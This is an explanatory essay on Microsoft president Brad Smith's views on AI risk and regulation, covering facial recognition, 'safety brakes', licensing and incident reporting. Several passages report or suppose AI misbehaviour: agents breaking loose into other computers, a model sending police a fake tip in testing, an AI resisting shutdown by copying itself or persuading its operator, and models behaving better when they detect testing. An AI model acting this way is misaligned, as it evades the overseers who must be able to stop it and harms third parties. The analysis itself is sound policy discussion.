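# Brad Smith's public views on AI risk, regulation and geopolitics

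## Brad Smith's role at Microsoft and the origins of his views on AI

Brad Smith is the vice chair and president of Microsoft and the executive who most often speaks for the company on law and public policy. He deals with governments, courts and regulators, while Satya Nadella, the chief executive, runs the business. Since 2018, Smith has argued that artificial intelligence needs laws, including laws that would bind Microsoft. His early proposals concerned cyberattacks and facial recognition, but he has since turned to the most capable AI systems and the competition between the United States and China to supply them to the rest of the world.

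Smith is a lawyer who studied at Columbia and spent some years at the Washington firm Covington & Burling before joining Microsoft in 1993. According to *Commissioner — Brad Smith*, a profile from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, he first led the company's European legal team from Paris, became general counsel in 2002, and spent the following decade settling Microsoft's antitrust disputes with governments and competitors. He now leads roughly 2,000 business, legal and corporate affairs staff in 54 countries, whose work includes AI, cybersecurity, privacy, human rights and immigration. He was still Microsoft's president in October 2026, when The Express Tribune ran a Reuters report on his latest call for regulation, *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026).

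Officials have reasons to listen to Smith beyond the size of his employer. He has testified before Congress many times and spent years dealing with regulators in Brussels and Washington. Microsoft also brought four lawsuits against the US government between 2013 and 2018 over the privacy of its customers' data, which gives him some credibility on state surveillance. The New York Times once called him "a de facto ambassador for the technology industry at large", a phrase Microsoft often repeats in its publicity. Smith usually writes on the company's blog and says "we", so his opinions are often hard to distinguish from Microsoft's official position.

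### What Microsoft has at stake

Microsoft sells AI at nearly every level. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June 2026, lists data centers, chips of its own design, a platform for building AI applications, and the Copilot assistants in its office software. Azure, which rents out computing power over the internet, brought in more than $100 billion that year, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. Its customers include companies and governments around the world. Microsoft therefore benefits from laws that make these customers more confident in AI, but loses money if a law stops it from serving some of them.

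*AI won't become a bubble* (Edwards, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that in November 2025 Microsoft owned about 27% of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, then valued at $500 billion, and that OpenAI had just agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. "We feel good about the investments we've made," Smith told the magazine. Edwards says Microsoft paid $13 billion for the stake. An analysis of Microsoft's accounts reposted on bubbles.town treats that figure as the total commitment, of which Microsoft had paid $11.8 billion by the end of March 2026. It still puts the stake at about 27%.

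The two companies changed their terms on April 27, 2026, a date that comes from eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract*. Under the agreement, as Microsoft announced it:

- Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI may now license them to others too.
- OpenAI may sell through any cloud provider. Azure remains its main one, and new products normally appear there first.
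- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft no longer pays a share in return.

The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Parts of the earlier deal depended on whether OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. As a result, less of Microsoft's money now depends on when anyone declares that AGI has been achieved.

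Microsoft has a strong financial interest in OpenAI's growth. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI generated $10 billion of the company's revenue in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of the total. That was more than each of three other businesses brought in: Xbox, search and advertising, and Windows PC licenses together with Surface devices.

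Microsoft has also been diversifying beyond OpenAI. It holds an investment in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief rivals, and *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) notes that it has put Anthropic's Claude models into parts of Copilot. It also builds its own frontier models, a term for the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes the company as free to compete with OpenAI directly. So when Smith proposes a rule for developers of frontier models, or for the data centers that run them, he represents a company that is a developer, host, customer and shareholder. That doesn't make the rule a bad one, but it is a reason to ask each time which of those businesses the rule would help.

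### Tools and weapons

*Tools and Weapons: The Promise and the Peril of the Digital Age*, which Smith published in 2019 with Microsoft communications executive Carol Ann Browne, sets out the idea that runs through his work, that any powerful technology can be used as a tool or a weapon. "The more powerful the tool, the more formidable the weapon," he told the World Economic Forum in a 2024 interview. A year before the book came out, he had made the same point with an everyday example, saying that a person can sweep the floor with a broom or hit somebody over the head with it.

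If the same technology does both good and harm, a general ban also loses the benefits, so Smith tends to look for rules on particular uses. And if the harm grows with the technology's power, leaving the most powerful technologies to the market gets riskier every year. The book's thesis, as he summarized it for Microsoft Research (2020), is that technology companies must do more and governments must move faster. Its best-known maxim is that people should ask what computers should do instead of what they can do. Smith repeated it in May 2023, when he published a blueprint for governing AI, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

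Microsoft answered the "should" question with six principles for AI: fairness, privacy and security, safety and reliability, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. Smith calls accountability the bedrock. In his view, machines must be accountable to people, and the people who build them to society. He said in the 2020 interview that writing principles down is the easy part, and that a company then has to turn them into policies, engineering standards and staff training, with a way to check compliance. Since the principles bind only those who accept them, he saw law as the only remedy for everyone else.

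He also argued that digital technology had gone without regulation for longer than any other important technology since the 1850s. He meant health and safety standards like those for food, medicines, cars and aircraft, and in that narrower sense he had a point. As a claim about regulation in general, it is a bit strong, since he had spent ten years settling antitrust cases.

The comparison with a broom is limited because a broom makes no decisions, so any danger comes from the person using it. Smith could see this problem, since in the same interview he described AI as giving machines the power to make decisions that only people could make before. But the harms he wrote about in these years were mostly human misuse and faulty products. The comparison is a poor fit for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, because part of the worry is that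 nobody would control it.

### A Geneva Convention for cyberspace

Smith was already calling for international rules before the book came out. In February 2017, at the RSA security conference in San Francisco, he proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention", a treaty under which governments would promise not to launch peacetime cyberattacks on civilian targets, technology companies or critical infrastructure such as power grids. Governments would also report software flaws they found to the software's makers instead of keeping them to use as weapons. An independent body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and name the states behind them.

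No such treaty followed. The nearest result was the Paris Call of 2018, a voluntary declaration on cybersecurity that companies and civil society groups could sign alongside governments. Smith came to see this looser form as an advantage, and in 2024 he called it a blueprint for other problems, such as protecting elections from deepfakes.

The 2017 proposal was for governments to restrain themselves, and Microsoft stood to gain from it because attackers were exploiting its software. The next campaign was harder for the company because it concerned something Microsoft sold.

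### The facial recognition campaign

In June 2018, while Americans argued over the separation of migrant children from their parents at the southern border, people noticed an old Microsoft marketing post about a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The post mentioned that the agency might use facial recognition. Critics, including some inside the company, wanted the contract canceled. Smith replied on July 13 in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018). He wrote that the contract covered email, calendars and document management and involved no facial recognition. He also asked Congress to regulate the technology, starting with a bipartisan expert commission like the one that studied the September 11 attacks.

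Smith gave a democratic reason and a commercial one for not relying on Microsoft to set its own limits. He argued that elected representatives should make decisions that trade public safety against civil liberty, and he thought it odd to ask unelected companies to regulate an elected government. He also argued that restraint by one seller achieves little if an agency can buy the same thing from another. Microsoft had already turned down some deals on human rights grounds. Without what he called a regulatory floor, he said, the business would go to whichever seller asked the fewest questions, and companies would have to choose between acting responsibly and keeping their market share.

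The same day, Michael Posner, a human rights specialist at New York University, accepted Smith's concern but questioned his remedy. In *How Microsoft Is Sparking a Crucial Conversation on Facial Recognition Technology*, Posner (2018) praised Smith's leadership but wanted companies to develop clear industry standards of their own. Smith partly met this request in December, when he announced six principles for Microsoft's facial recognition business, to take effect by the end of March 2019, but he never accepted that such principles could replace a law.

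By December 2018, Smith had dropped the idea of waiting for a commission. On December 6 he published a second post, Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, and gave a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. In the transcript, Brookings' *Facial Recognition* (2018), the host thanks Microsoft for its long-standing financial support. Smith wanted legislatures to act in 2019, and he now proposed specific laws on bias, privacy and state surveillance. Five days later, ACLU of Washington's *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build* (2018) responded to him on all three. The group, the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, shared almost all of his concerns about the danger but disagreed with most of his proposals.

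Smith noted that facial recognition systems made more errors with women and people of color. He wanted the law to make sellers document what their products could and could not do, and open them to independent testing through a software interface. The law would also require trained people to review any result before it led to a serious decision about someone. He thought that if a single important state required the testing, buyers everywhere would have access to the results, a lesson Microsoft had learned from regulation in Brussels. The ACLU objected that accuracy is only part of the problem, because police who already watch some communities more than others will use an accurate system to watch them even more closely.

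His privacy proposal was the weakest of the set. Shops would post a conspicuous notice that they used facial recognition, and the law would treat anyone who then walked in as having consented. Customers who objected could shop elsewhere. But the ACLU pointed out that people with little money or limited mobility can't do that when the only grocery store nearby has the cameras. Smith conceded that Europe already went further on consent and defended his version as a quick first step. It would also have left companies free to sell facial recognition to shops, and his post said that Microsoft was helping stores use this sort of technology.

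The sharpest disagreement was over surveillance. Smith warned of a government able to follow "everyone everywhere" and invoked Orwell's *1984*. But the limit he drafted covered only continuous tracking of specified individuals, for which police would need a court order or an emergency that threatened death or serious injury. The ACLU quickly and correctly noted that the text, whatever Smith intended, might not cover a city that scanned every face in every street without singling anyone out.

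Smith and the ACLU disagreed more fundamentally about whether the technology had to spread at all. Smith assumed it would and asked how to make it safe. The ACLU thought the public should first decide whether it wanted the technology, and called on Microsoft to stop selling it to governments and to support a federal moratorium.

Smith said at Brookings that people in Silicon Valley assumed Microsoft wanted regulation because it was behind. He replied that it was ahead, as its algorithms had just come out at or near the top in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. Those results could raise a different suspicion about Microsoft's commercial motive, since a law that forces every seller to submit to public testing is very good for the seller with the best scores. Independent testing was still a sound idea, because buyers would have benefited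 whichever company scored highest.

The results were modest. Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed a facial recognition law in 2020 that Smith still cites as a model because it did not try to solve everything at once. Congress passed nothing comparable. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith said that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law was in place. IBM and Amazon had announced restrictions the same week. This showed that large companies could hold back without a law, at least under heavy public pressure. Their restraint was closer to what the ACLU had asked of Microsoft in 2018 than to what Smith had proposed. But smaller firms such as Clearview AI kept selling to the police, much as Smith had predicted in his argument about competition.

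Smith's later campaigns on AI follow the same pattern. He describes the danger in stronger terms than most executives would and asks for a law before the product has spread too far to control. He proposes a specific, fairly narrow law that Microsoft could comply with while continuing to sell the product. In the meantime, the company voluntarily adopts some of the same rules.

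## How dangerous Smith thinks AI is, and his case for safety brakes

Smith sees several separate dangers in AI, and his ranking of them has changed with events. In 2023 he worried most about deepfakes and foreign propaganda. By May 2026 he put cyberattacks first, and that October he warned that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own by operating other software, could escape the control of the people who run them. His remedy for the gravest cases has changed much less. He wants a safety brake, a built-in way for people to slow down or shut off an AI system.

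### The risks he names

In *Governing AI*, a May 2023 speech in Washington, Smith called foreign influence operations "what we worry about most" and named the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments. He wanted the public to know when AI had generated what they were seeing, and wanted protection against people who alter genuine material to deceive or defraud. These offenses predate AI, which is a better tool for committing them, and they fit his comparison with a broom.

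Three years later, Smith gave a different answer in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of his podcast Tools and Weapons recorded in May 2026. He and Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister who now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in software that the company had let only selected users try it. Smith noted that Mythos was a general-purpose model that happened to have this skill, which both governments and ransomware gangs could use. He said security officials had tended to start with bioweapons and nuclear weapons, with some reason, but "the real issue is cyberattacks", because far more people try to break into computers every day than try to make biological viruses or nuclear bombs.

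That ranks the risks by how often people attempt them rather than how bad they would be. Smith more or less granted this when he said that one pandemic a century is more than enough. Microsoft also sells security software and is a constant target for hackers, so he knows cybersecurity well and may be inclined to put it first.

He has also worried about AI that people deliberately put in charge of critical infrastructure. In August 2023, he told CNBC that any government, military or other organization using AI to automate such infrastructure must keep humans in control (Taylor, 2023, *Microsoft president Brad Smith warns A.I. could be weaponized*). In 2026, he raised a different problem, warning that AI agents could "break loose" and get into other people's computers (Constantin, 2026, *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft's Brad Smith tells the BBC*).

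Smith had recent cases to point to, as Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to disclose rogue behavior by their own agents, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*. Constantin mentions an Anthropic model that sent police a fake murder tip during testing. On October 13, the day after the BBC published its interview, Smith told reporters in Dublin that industry and governments must "act with urgency", according to an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026).

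Smith's best-known remark on human extinction was less reassuring than the headline of Pitchers's report on it, *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*. Smith told Euronews in Brussels in June 2023 that AI needed safety brakes at several layers, and that "if we do that well, we'll recognise that this is not an existential risk". He was claiming that people could manage the danger if they built these brakes well, which nobody had yet done.

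In 2024 Smith told the Spanish newspaper El País that the brake was meant for a runaway AI that tried to control or extinguish humanity. Windows Central's *Microsoft president compares artificial intelligence to Terminator* quotes the passage. He said about fifty films had the same plot, in which people win by turning the machine off, and concluded that "we better have a way to slow down or turn off AI". Films are poor evidence, and the one he named undercuts his argument, since the computer in the *Terminator* series starts a nuclear war because people try to switch it off.

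### "Years, if not many decades"

Smith made his clearest forecast about superintelligence to reporters in Britain on November 30, 2023. Earlier that month, OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and quickly rehired him. Reuters had reported that shortbefore the firing, researchers wrote to the board about a project called Q*, which some thought might be a breakthrough toward AGI. Smith rejected the idea that OpenAI had found anything dangerous. "There's absolutely no probability that you're going to see this so-called AGI ..." he told reporters (Coulter, Reuters, 2023). He said it would take "years, if not many decades," but that the time to focus on safety was now.

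Smith said "AGI", but computers "more powerful than people" sound more like superintelligence, and Coulter reported it that way. OpenAI's definition of AGI, systems that surpass people at most economically valuable tasks, is easier to meet. The 12-month claim proved correct under either definition. At the end of November 2024, the best models could pass professional exams and write short programs, but they could not do most paid work without people, let alone outdo people at nearly everything. The prediction was fairly safe, though "absolutely no probability" claimed more certainty than anyone could have had. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and had good reason to calm things down the month he made it.

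The longer forecast is harder to test, because "years, if not many decades" covers almost any date from the mid-2020s to the end of the century. The early end of that range still looks reasonable, but the late end no longer does. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year, about four years after Smith spoke.

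The scenario is not proof. It depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, and the group has revised its timelines since publishing it. Even so, anyone who says "many decades" in late 2026 needs to explain why, and Smith gave no argument for it in 2023. He does not seem to have offered a new date since, and the closest he has come is a remark about jobs.

### Jobs over 25 years

In Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (June 2026), Smith said of AI's effect on work and the economy, "This is going to unfold over 25 years, not two-and-a-half." He thought even 25 years would be a record for completely transforming an economy. He thought technology leaders habitually overestimate how fast a technology will arrive and underestimate people. He also said that entrepreneurs find it easier to raise money if investors expect the change to come soon.

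Microsoft does have that incentive, but it also has an opposing one, because it sells much of its office software by the user. "If the world's people don't have jobs, then neither do we," Smith wrote in a blog post that GeekWire quoted. The post, Microsoft's *AI, jobs, and the next generation* (2026), responded to students who had booed AI at graduation ceremonies that spring. It opens with the painter Paul Delaroche, who saw an early photograph and declared painting dead. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Microsoft president says AI’s future should be shaped by people*, Smith acknowledges the worries about entry-level jobs but expects adoption to take decades. He kept to that estimate in Dublin that October, as The Irish Times reported in *AI’s impact on jobs market may take 25 years to play out* (2026).

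History mostly supports Smith's expectation of slow change across the economy as a whole. But particular occupations can still change very quickly, and a 25-year average is little comfort to a graduate who can't find a first job. On Smith's podcast, Sunak argued that change would be faster, pointing out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while the internet took seven years. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a company. The *AI 2027* scenario gives a better reason to doubt that change will be slow. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn to use them and firms had to rearrange work around them. AI that could do a whole job by itself would require much less of both.

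Smith's calm about jobs is consistent with his urgency about safety. Transforming an economy takes millions of decisions by employers, but one badly controlled system could black out a city.

### The argument for a brake

Smith argues for safety brakes because he predicts that organizations will use AI to run systems that can hurt people when they go wrong. He says people must stay in control of any such system, which in practice means being able to slow it or stop it. He sees no reason to wait, and said in the El País interview that people can work on today's problems and tomorrow's at the same time.

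Smith's case for safety brakes does not depend on superintelligence. A mediocre AI could do serious damage to a water system, which is why Smith could dismiss the talk about Q* and ask for brakes in the same conversation. He has recommended brakes as protection against both damage to infrastructure and human extinction. The argument is persuasive for infrastructure but less convincing for extinction, because a brake that stops a faulty program may not stop a system that can foresee the brake and work around it.

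The brake also acts only on systems that are already running, so it does nothing to slow the development of the next model. Smith has shown little patience for the idea of slowing development. After Anthropic wrote in June 2026 about its benefits, he told Axios that anyone who thinks the technology is moving too fast should take their own foot off the accelerator. That is hard to reconcile with his 2018 argument about facial recognition that restraint by one seller achieves little if others keep selling.

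### Elevators, trains and circuit breakers

The 2023 version of the brake covered AI that controls critical infrastructure. Smith's examples were the electrical grid, the water supply and city traffic. Under the blueprint Microsoft published alongside the speech, the government would decide which of these systems were risky enough to need a brake. Operators would have to build the brake in from the start and test it regularly, and the government would make sure they did.

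To show that the idea was familiar, Smith told the story of Elisha Otis, the elevator inventor. In the 1850s people were unwilling to stand in a metal box while a cable hoisted it. At the New York World's Fair in 1854, Otis rode up on an open platform and had the cable cut, and a brake he had fitted held the platform in place. Smith's point was partly commercial. Modern cities need tall buildings, tall buildings need elevators, and people would not ride in elevators until they trusted them. He also cited the emergency brakes on school buses and high-speed trains, and the circuit breakers that protect the wiring in a house.

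Some of these devices work automatically. Otis's brake had a spring that pushed catches into the guide rails when the rope went slack, and a circuit breaker trips when too much current flows. On a bus, a person has to decide to brake. Smith mostly describes this last kind, with people who can slow the AI or turn it off, but an AI system can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. An automatic brake would be quicker but much harder to design. Slack in a rope and excess current are easy to measure, while engineers have no comparable single reading that shows when an AI has begun to make bad decisions.

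Smith wanted two brakes on each system, one at the power company and one in the data center where the model ran. The data center would need a license, and its owner would have to meet security requirements to keep it. Microsoft runs data centers that would probably qualify, so the rule could bring it business. Smith anticipated this suspicion and replied that any company can build and operate its own data center, as many infrastructure providers already do. That is true, although a small utility would find it easier to rent from Microsoft than to get its own license.

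### A city's power grid

Suppose a utility lets an AI run a city's power grid. Every few seconds the system predicts demand, tells generators how much to produce and decides which lines carry the power. On a very hot evening, a faulty sensor leads it to overload one line and cut off a district with a hospital. An engineer in the control room sees the mistake and uses the first brake. She might slow the system by making it wait for her approval before each action, or disconnect it and return the grid to ordinary control software and human dispatchers.

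If her brake fails, perhaps because an intruder has taken over the control room's computers, she calls the data center, where staff can stop the model on the machines that run it. This second brake is useful because whatever went wrong at the utility probably won't have affected the data center too.

The minute after the AI is switched off matters more than the switch itself. A stopped elevator can hang safely in its shaft for hours, but a grid has to match supply with demand all the time. If nothing takes over from the AI, the brake may cause the blackout it was supposed to prevent. A hospital or a traffic system would have similar trouble. So a law requiring only an off switch would be too weak, because the utility would also need a tested fallback and staff who still knew how to run the grid without AI. Those staff would get less practice the better the AI performed.

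Smith's proposal can accommodate this objection, because he consistently talks about slowing a system as well as turning it off, and regular tests could include handing control back to people. The data center's brake is harder to defend against it, because technicians can see their servers but not the state of the grid. They would need to know in advance when the utility wanted them to act, and what to do if they couldn't reach anyone there.

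### The 2026 version and its limits

The brake that Smith described to the BBC in October 2026 would cover AI that controls autonomous devices as well as critical infrastructure. According to Constantin, the brake would sit with the companies running the models and in the cloud infrastructure the models run on. The cloud brake is much like the data center brake of 2023, but the other brake has moved from the power company to the company running the model. Smith may still want the power company to have its own switch and have left it out of a short answer.

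The change makes sense if the worry is agents. When an agent breaks into a power company from outside, the company can't control it, and only the firm running the model or the cloud hosting it can shut it down. A model company could also stop a faulty model for all its customers at once. But on Constantin's account, the rule might not require a brake for an agent that was meant to do office work and started breaking into other companies' computers, because it would control neither a device nor any infrastructure.

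Moving the brake also gives a few companies, mostly American, the power to switch off systems in other countries. Sunak told Smith in May that European governments already worry about what he called "the famed kill switch", the possibility that Washington could use their dependence on American technology as leverage. Washington could use a safety brake in an American cloud the same way. A law requiring one would have to specify who may use it and on whose orders, and foreign customers would have to believe that those rules would be followed in a crisis.

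Neither version covers copies of a model that run somewhere else. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and a thief can do much the same with a stolen model. Smith partly addressed this in 2023 by proposing that the most powerful models run only in licensed data centers, with security rules and export controls to prevent theft. That could work well for a law-abiding utility, but it would do little about a ransomware gang with its own copy, even though cyberattacks are the risk Smith put first in 2026.

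A sufficiently capable AI might also resist the brake, because being switched off would keep it from achieving almost any goal it had. It might behave well until it had copied itself elsewhere, or persuade the engineer that stopping it would be a mistake. A second brake in the data center would help only while the system was still running there. Smith does not seem to have answered this objection, so his proposal is much stronger for power grids than for the runaway AI he also had in mind.

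## The rules Smith wants for AI

Smith has wanted binding rules for the most capable AI models since 2023, but his proposals have changed. He first asked for licenses, said much less about them in 2025, and in October 2026 called for mandatory incident reports and raised the possibility of government evaluators approving frontier models before release. By then, the US government had used a law written for another purpose to take two of those models off the market.

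### The 2023 blueprint

Smith presented a five-point plan in Washington on May 25, 2023, nine days after Sam Altman had called for AI licensing before a Senate subcommittee. He wanted the government to start with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published that January. An executive order would require federal agencies to buy certain AI services only from suppliers who attested that they followed the guide. This would have needed no new law, and Microsoft promised to apply the guide to all its services anyway.

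The plan also included safety brakes for AI systems that control critical infrastructure. Microsoft would publish an annual transparency report on its AI, and Congress would pay for computing power so that university researchers could study the technology. Smith suggested sharing the cost and the computing power with democratic allies. He also wanted companies and governments to work together on issues such as deepfakes and job training, but this proposal contained few firm commitments.

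He called the remaining point the most substantive. It divided the AI industry into layers with separate duties:

- Applications, such as a chatbot or a bank's mortgage software, would mostly fall under existing law. A bank that discriminates by race cannot escape liability by blaming a machine. Regulators would need specialists who could analyze the software.
- Developers of the most powerful models would need a license from a new federal agency before deployment. They would tell the agency about their tests and meet safety requirements, then go on monitoring the model and reporting problems.
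- Owners of the data centers running those models would need their own license, with duties on physical security, cybersecurity and export controls.

Smith tied the layers together with an idea from banking. Banks must follow "know your customer" rules, which require them to check who their clients are so that criminals can't easily launder money through them. Smith's version, which he called KY3C, covered the cloud, the customer and the content. A developer would have to know which data centers its model was built and run in, whoever sold access would have to know the buyers, and everyone would need to know which content AI had generated. Spotting misuse is harder than checking identities, because a cloud company would have to look at what its customers do with a model, and Smith had spent years in court defending the privacy of customers' data.

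### Licensing in 2023 and after

Smith wanted companies to need a license to deploy a class of powerful models, which lawmakers would have to define. A startup building an app on someone else's model would not need one. He wanted the agency to issue licenses quickly so that licensing would not slow innovation.

In September 2023, Smith argued for licensing AI before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had just proposed an independent body to license advanced models and some high-risk uses of AI. Smith supported licenses for both. This went further than his speech in May, when he had wanted to leave most applications to existing law. He also made the case for licensing that year at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London.

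By 2025 Smith had stopped campaigning for licensing. In a January essay on American AI, he warned against slowing the private sector with heavy-handed regulation. When he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in May, he talked mainly about electricity, skilled workers, research funding and exports. At the same hearing Altman, who had asked for licensing two years earlier, said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Smith does not seem to have renounced licensing the way Altman did.

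Congress was very unlikely to pass a licensing law in 2025, so this may have been tactical. But it fits badly with Smith's theory that a technology gets more dangerous as it gets more powerful, which would make the case for licenses stronger in 2025 than in 2023.

In India in February 2026, Smith said that AI companies can behave responsibly on matters like child safety and jobs even if no law requires it (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). He may only have meant that companies should act while governments debate, as Microsoft did on facial recognition. But he argued then that responsible companies lose business to careless ones unless the law binds both. The same argument applies to child safety, because a chatbot company that turns away young teenagers may just send them to a competitor.

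### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department cited a cybersecurity risk and used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. A few weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted. Nolan (2026) interviewed Smith in July for *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*. By then, Fable 5 was back online and OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 to the public.

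According to Smith, officials asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market, and when Anthropic refused, they turned to export controls, the only regulatory tool they had. He defended the decision to act, saying the government had information that led it to see an urgent danger. But he said it lacked the right tools, and that businesses can't plan under the resulting "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

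That description was accurate. President Trump had signed an executive order that month creating a voluntary review of models before release and expressly avoiding a licensing system. Anthropic then faced consequences for saying no. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic went through different processes within weeks of each other, and that the government published no standard for either.

Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law. They determine which foreign countries and people may receive a technology, so they contain no test of whether a model is safe enough to sell at home. American law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which may be why Anthropic could not simply keep serving its American customers. Legal experts doubted that the order would have survived a court challenge.

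Smith's defense of the decision is harder to judge, because he takes the government's view of the danger on trust. He also had commercial reasons to criticize the tool while staying on good terms with Washington. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and sells its models, and the episode had made foreign customers worry about losing access to American AI.

His complaint was also a good argument for the license he had proposed in 2023. A licensing agency could have told Anthropic in advance what it would test and which results would stop a release, and a court could have reviewed the decision. In July, Smith asked for regulation with "enough of a touch that you can do what needs to be done", but he did not use the word "license".

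### What he asked for in October 2026

In a BBC podcast released on October 11, Smith said AI was advancing "faster than the speed of safety" and asked for global rules. Constantin lists the measures as a safety brake, incident reports and evaluation of frontier models before release. In Dublin two days later, Smith said that AI needed effective standards and that the public had to have confidence in them. He also said companies needed to do more themselves, according to the AFP story in Deccan Chronicle.

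Smith wanted the law to require incident reports, so that victims would be told when a rogue AI agent had broken into their systems, much as companies already have to tell people about a data breach. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) had listed incident reporting among the expectations common to several voluntary frameworks.

A law would also have to say who must report an incident. Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent built on Anthropic's model and running in Microsoft's cloud, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server. The accountants may not notice, but Anthropic might find the break-in in its records of what the model did, and Microsoft might see unusual network traffic. If only one of the three has to report, the supplier may never find out. Requiring all three to report would give each a reason to look, but the supplier could get three confusing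 notices about the same break-in.

Smith called the evaluation of models the biggest and most important measure. The summary of Constantin's article lists government sign-off among the things Smith wants, but the body describes the issue as whether evaluators should sign off on models. Smith's comparison with aircraft certification suggests that he thinks they should. Requiring government approval before a model can go on sale amounts to licensing, so he seems to have returned to the central idea of his 2023 proposals under another name. He does not seem to have revived the proposals for a new federal agency or licensed data centers.

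In May 2026, Microsoft agreed to let Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test its models before deployment, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Mandatory testing would therefore require little more of Microsoft unless an evaluator refused to approve a model.

Smith made his proposals two weeks after the White House chose self-regulation. On September 29, six companies signed an accord there. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, but not Microsoft. The accord centers on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It carries no penalties. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, called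 it in many ways a positive step. Smith also called it a good step but said voluntary pledges were no longer enough.

That is hard to reconcile with what he said in India eight months earlier. The two statements are compatible only if he meant that companies can be trusted with child safety and jobs but not with agents that break into computers, a distinction he has not made himself. The simpler explanation is that he changed his mind because of what happened in between: the Mythos model, the June withdrawals and the security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. His October statement fits well with the one he made in July, when he complained that Washington was regulating without rules, because in October he suggested some rules.

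Nadella made a related argument in a post on X, saying that companies must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*). Smith asked for laws, while Nadella wrote mainly about engineering and industry standards.

### Milk, washing machines and aircraft

Smith told the BBC, "Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules ..." He added that every carton of milk in a grocery store is subject to rules and inspection, and that governments know how to regulate products this way and should apply that knowledge to AI. He had made nearly the same comparison in 2023, when he said AI would need a license, like an airplane, a car or some new foods.

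Safety law covers all these products, but most do not need government approval before sale. In the European Union, the maker of a washing machine normally tests it and declares that it meets the rules. American carmakers certify their own cars. Inspectors visit dairies and test milk samples, but they do not approve each new brand. Only the aircraft closely matches what Smith seems to want, because a regulator must certify the design before an airline can fly passengers in the plane.

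Aircraft certification can also go wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max, and 346 people died in two crashes. If AI companies understand their models much better than the evaluators do, governments will be tempted to delegate in the same way.

The claim that AI has fewer rules was too broad by 2026. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties already applied when Smith spoke, though many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses did not. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York passed a similar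 law. Laws on discrimination, fraud and privacy also apply to AI, as Smith said in 2023 with his example of the bank.

Smith's proposals would add to existing rules, even if the comparison with milk exaggerates how little regulation there was. Neither the AI Act nor the two state laws require a developer to get government approval before releasing a frontier model, and the incident rules don't generally require a company to tell people that its agent broke into their computers.

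The analogy is weakest on inspection. Dairies know which bacteria to look for. Heating milk to 72°C for 15 seconds kills the dangerous ones, and American inspectors can then check the milk against a limit of 20,000 bacteria per milliliter. Nobody has a comparable list of dangers for a general AI model. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes a continuing search for risks through open-ended testing, outside experts and incident monitoring. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, and customers can change what it can do after the test by giving it new tools or instructions.

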